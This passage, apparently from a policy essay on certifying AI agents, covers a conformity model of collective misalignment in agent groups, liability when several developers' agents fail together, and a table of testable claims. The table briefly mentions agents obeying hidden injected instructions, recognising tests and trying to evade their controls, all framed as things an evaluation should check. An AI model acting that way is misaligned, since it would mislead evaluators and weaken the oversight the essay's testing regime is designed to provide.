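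A more hopeful result comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. In their simulations, copies of one model choose between two opinions after seeing what all the others have chosen. If m is the share that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, an agent picks the first with probability

P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

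β measures conformity, and h measures each agent's own leaning toward the first of two opinions. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 4% of the time when all the others support the second. Let m be the share of the group supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. A large group that starts with the second opinion settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)], with about 94% still supporting that opinion even though they lean toward the first. When β is 2, a group can get stuck this way if h is below about 0.27.

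De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They then ran simulations for 20 pairs per model, and the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered. β and h can therefore predict how some groups behave, and a developer could publish both for its own model. But the agents in each group were identical and faced a simple choice, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. "Aligned" here only means following the model's usual leaning. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that no such study establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

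At least for now, the evidence is enough to reject a group rating calculated from the scores of agents tested individually. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds, in conditions close to its real use, because some failures take time to develop.

### Who makes the claim and who pays

If one company sells a ready-made team of agents, the team is the product, and the company can make the predictions and bear the penalty. If a business combines agents from several developers, only that business knows how the whole system is set up, so it would have to make the predictions. However, it may not have the skill to test the system, and it can't fix faults in another developer's model.

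Often nobody has designed the group of agents, so there is no one to submit a prediction for it. *Worse Together* (2026) examines settings where each user has a separate agent and the agents share something, such as a queue for code changes or a group food order. The users may want different things, and coordination can break down even if nobody has bad intentions. The operator of the shared service could at least make claims about that service, such as how quickly it can shut out an agent that misbehaves.

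Sharing a penalty among developers would also be difficult. If five developers' agents fail together and all five developers lose points, four may be penalised for the fifth's mistake. Testers could replay the run, replacing one agent at a time with a standard one, to see when the failure disappears. But sometimes any of several replacements would prevent the failure, or none would, and then no single agent is to blame. The same question arises in law, and Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) looks to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act for lessons on liability for agents. That act makes one authorised company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, which works because somebody puts the whole vehicle on the market.

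Developers could now make a more modest claim by predicting how their agents behave with a fixed set of partner agents, including a careless one and a dishonest one. The programme would provide these partners, much as Euro NCAP uses a standard dummy vehicle instead of testing a car against every other car on the road. This would show whether an agent goes along with a bad suggestion, but not what happens when the other agents ignore its objections, as they did in the agent teams Shen and colleagues studied.

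### Which claims suit the method now

| Claim | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes 95% of routine tasks | Good | Failures are frequent and usually easy to judge |
| It obeys at most 1% of hidden instructions of known types | Good | Testers can write new cases cheaply |
| It stays within its permissions under pressure | Partial | It may recognise the test, so checks of real sessions are needed too |
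| A team sold by one developer meets a stated failure rate | Partial | The developer can make the claim, but long tests of whole teams cost more |
| It causes serious harm less than once in a million runs | Poor | About three million clean runs would be necessary |
| It never tries to evade its controls | Poor | A sample can disprove this but never establish it |
| It behaves well with any mixture of other companies' agents | Poor | No single developer can make the prediction or fairly bear the penalty |

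All the cases where the scheme fits well involve a fixed version of one product and failure rates of perhaps 0.1% or more. A programme could start on these with existing methods. Where the scheme fits only partly, it depends mainly on access to records of real use, which developers would have to grant or a law would have to require.
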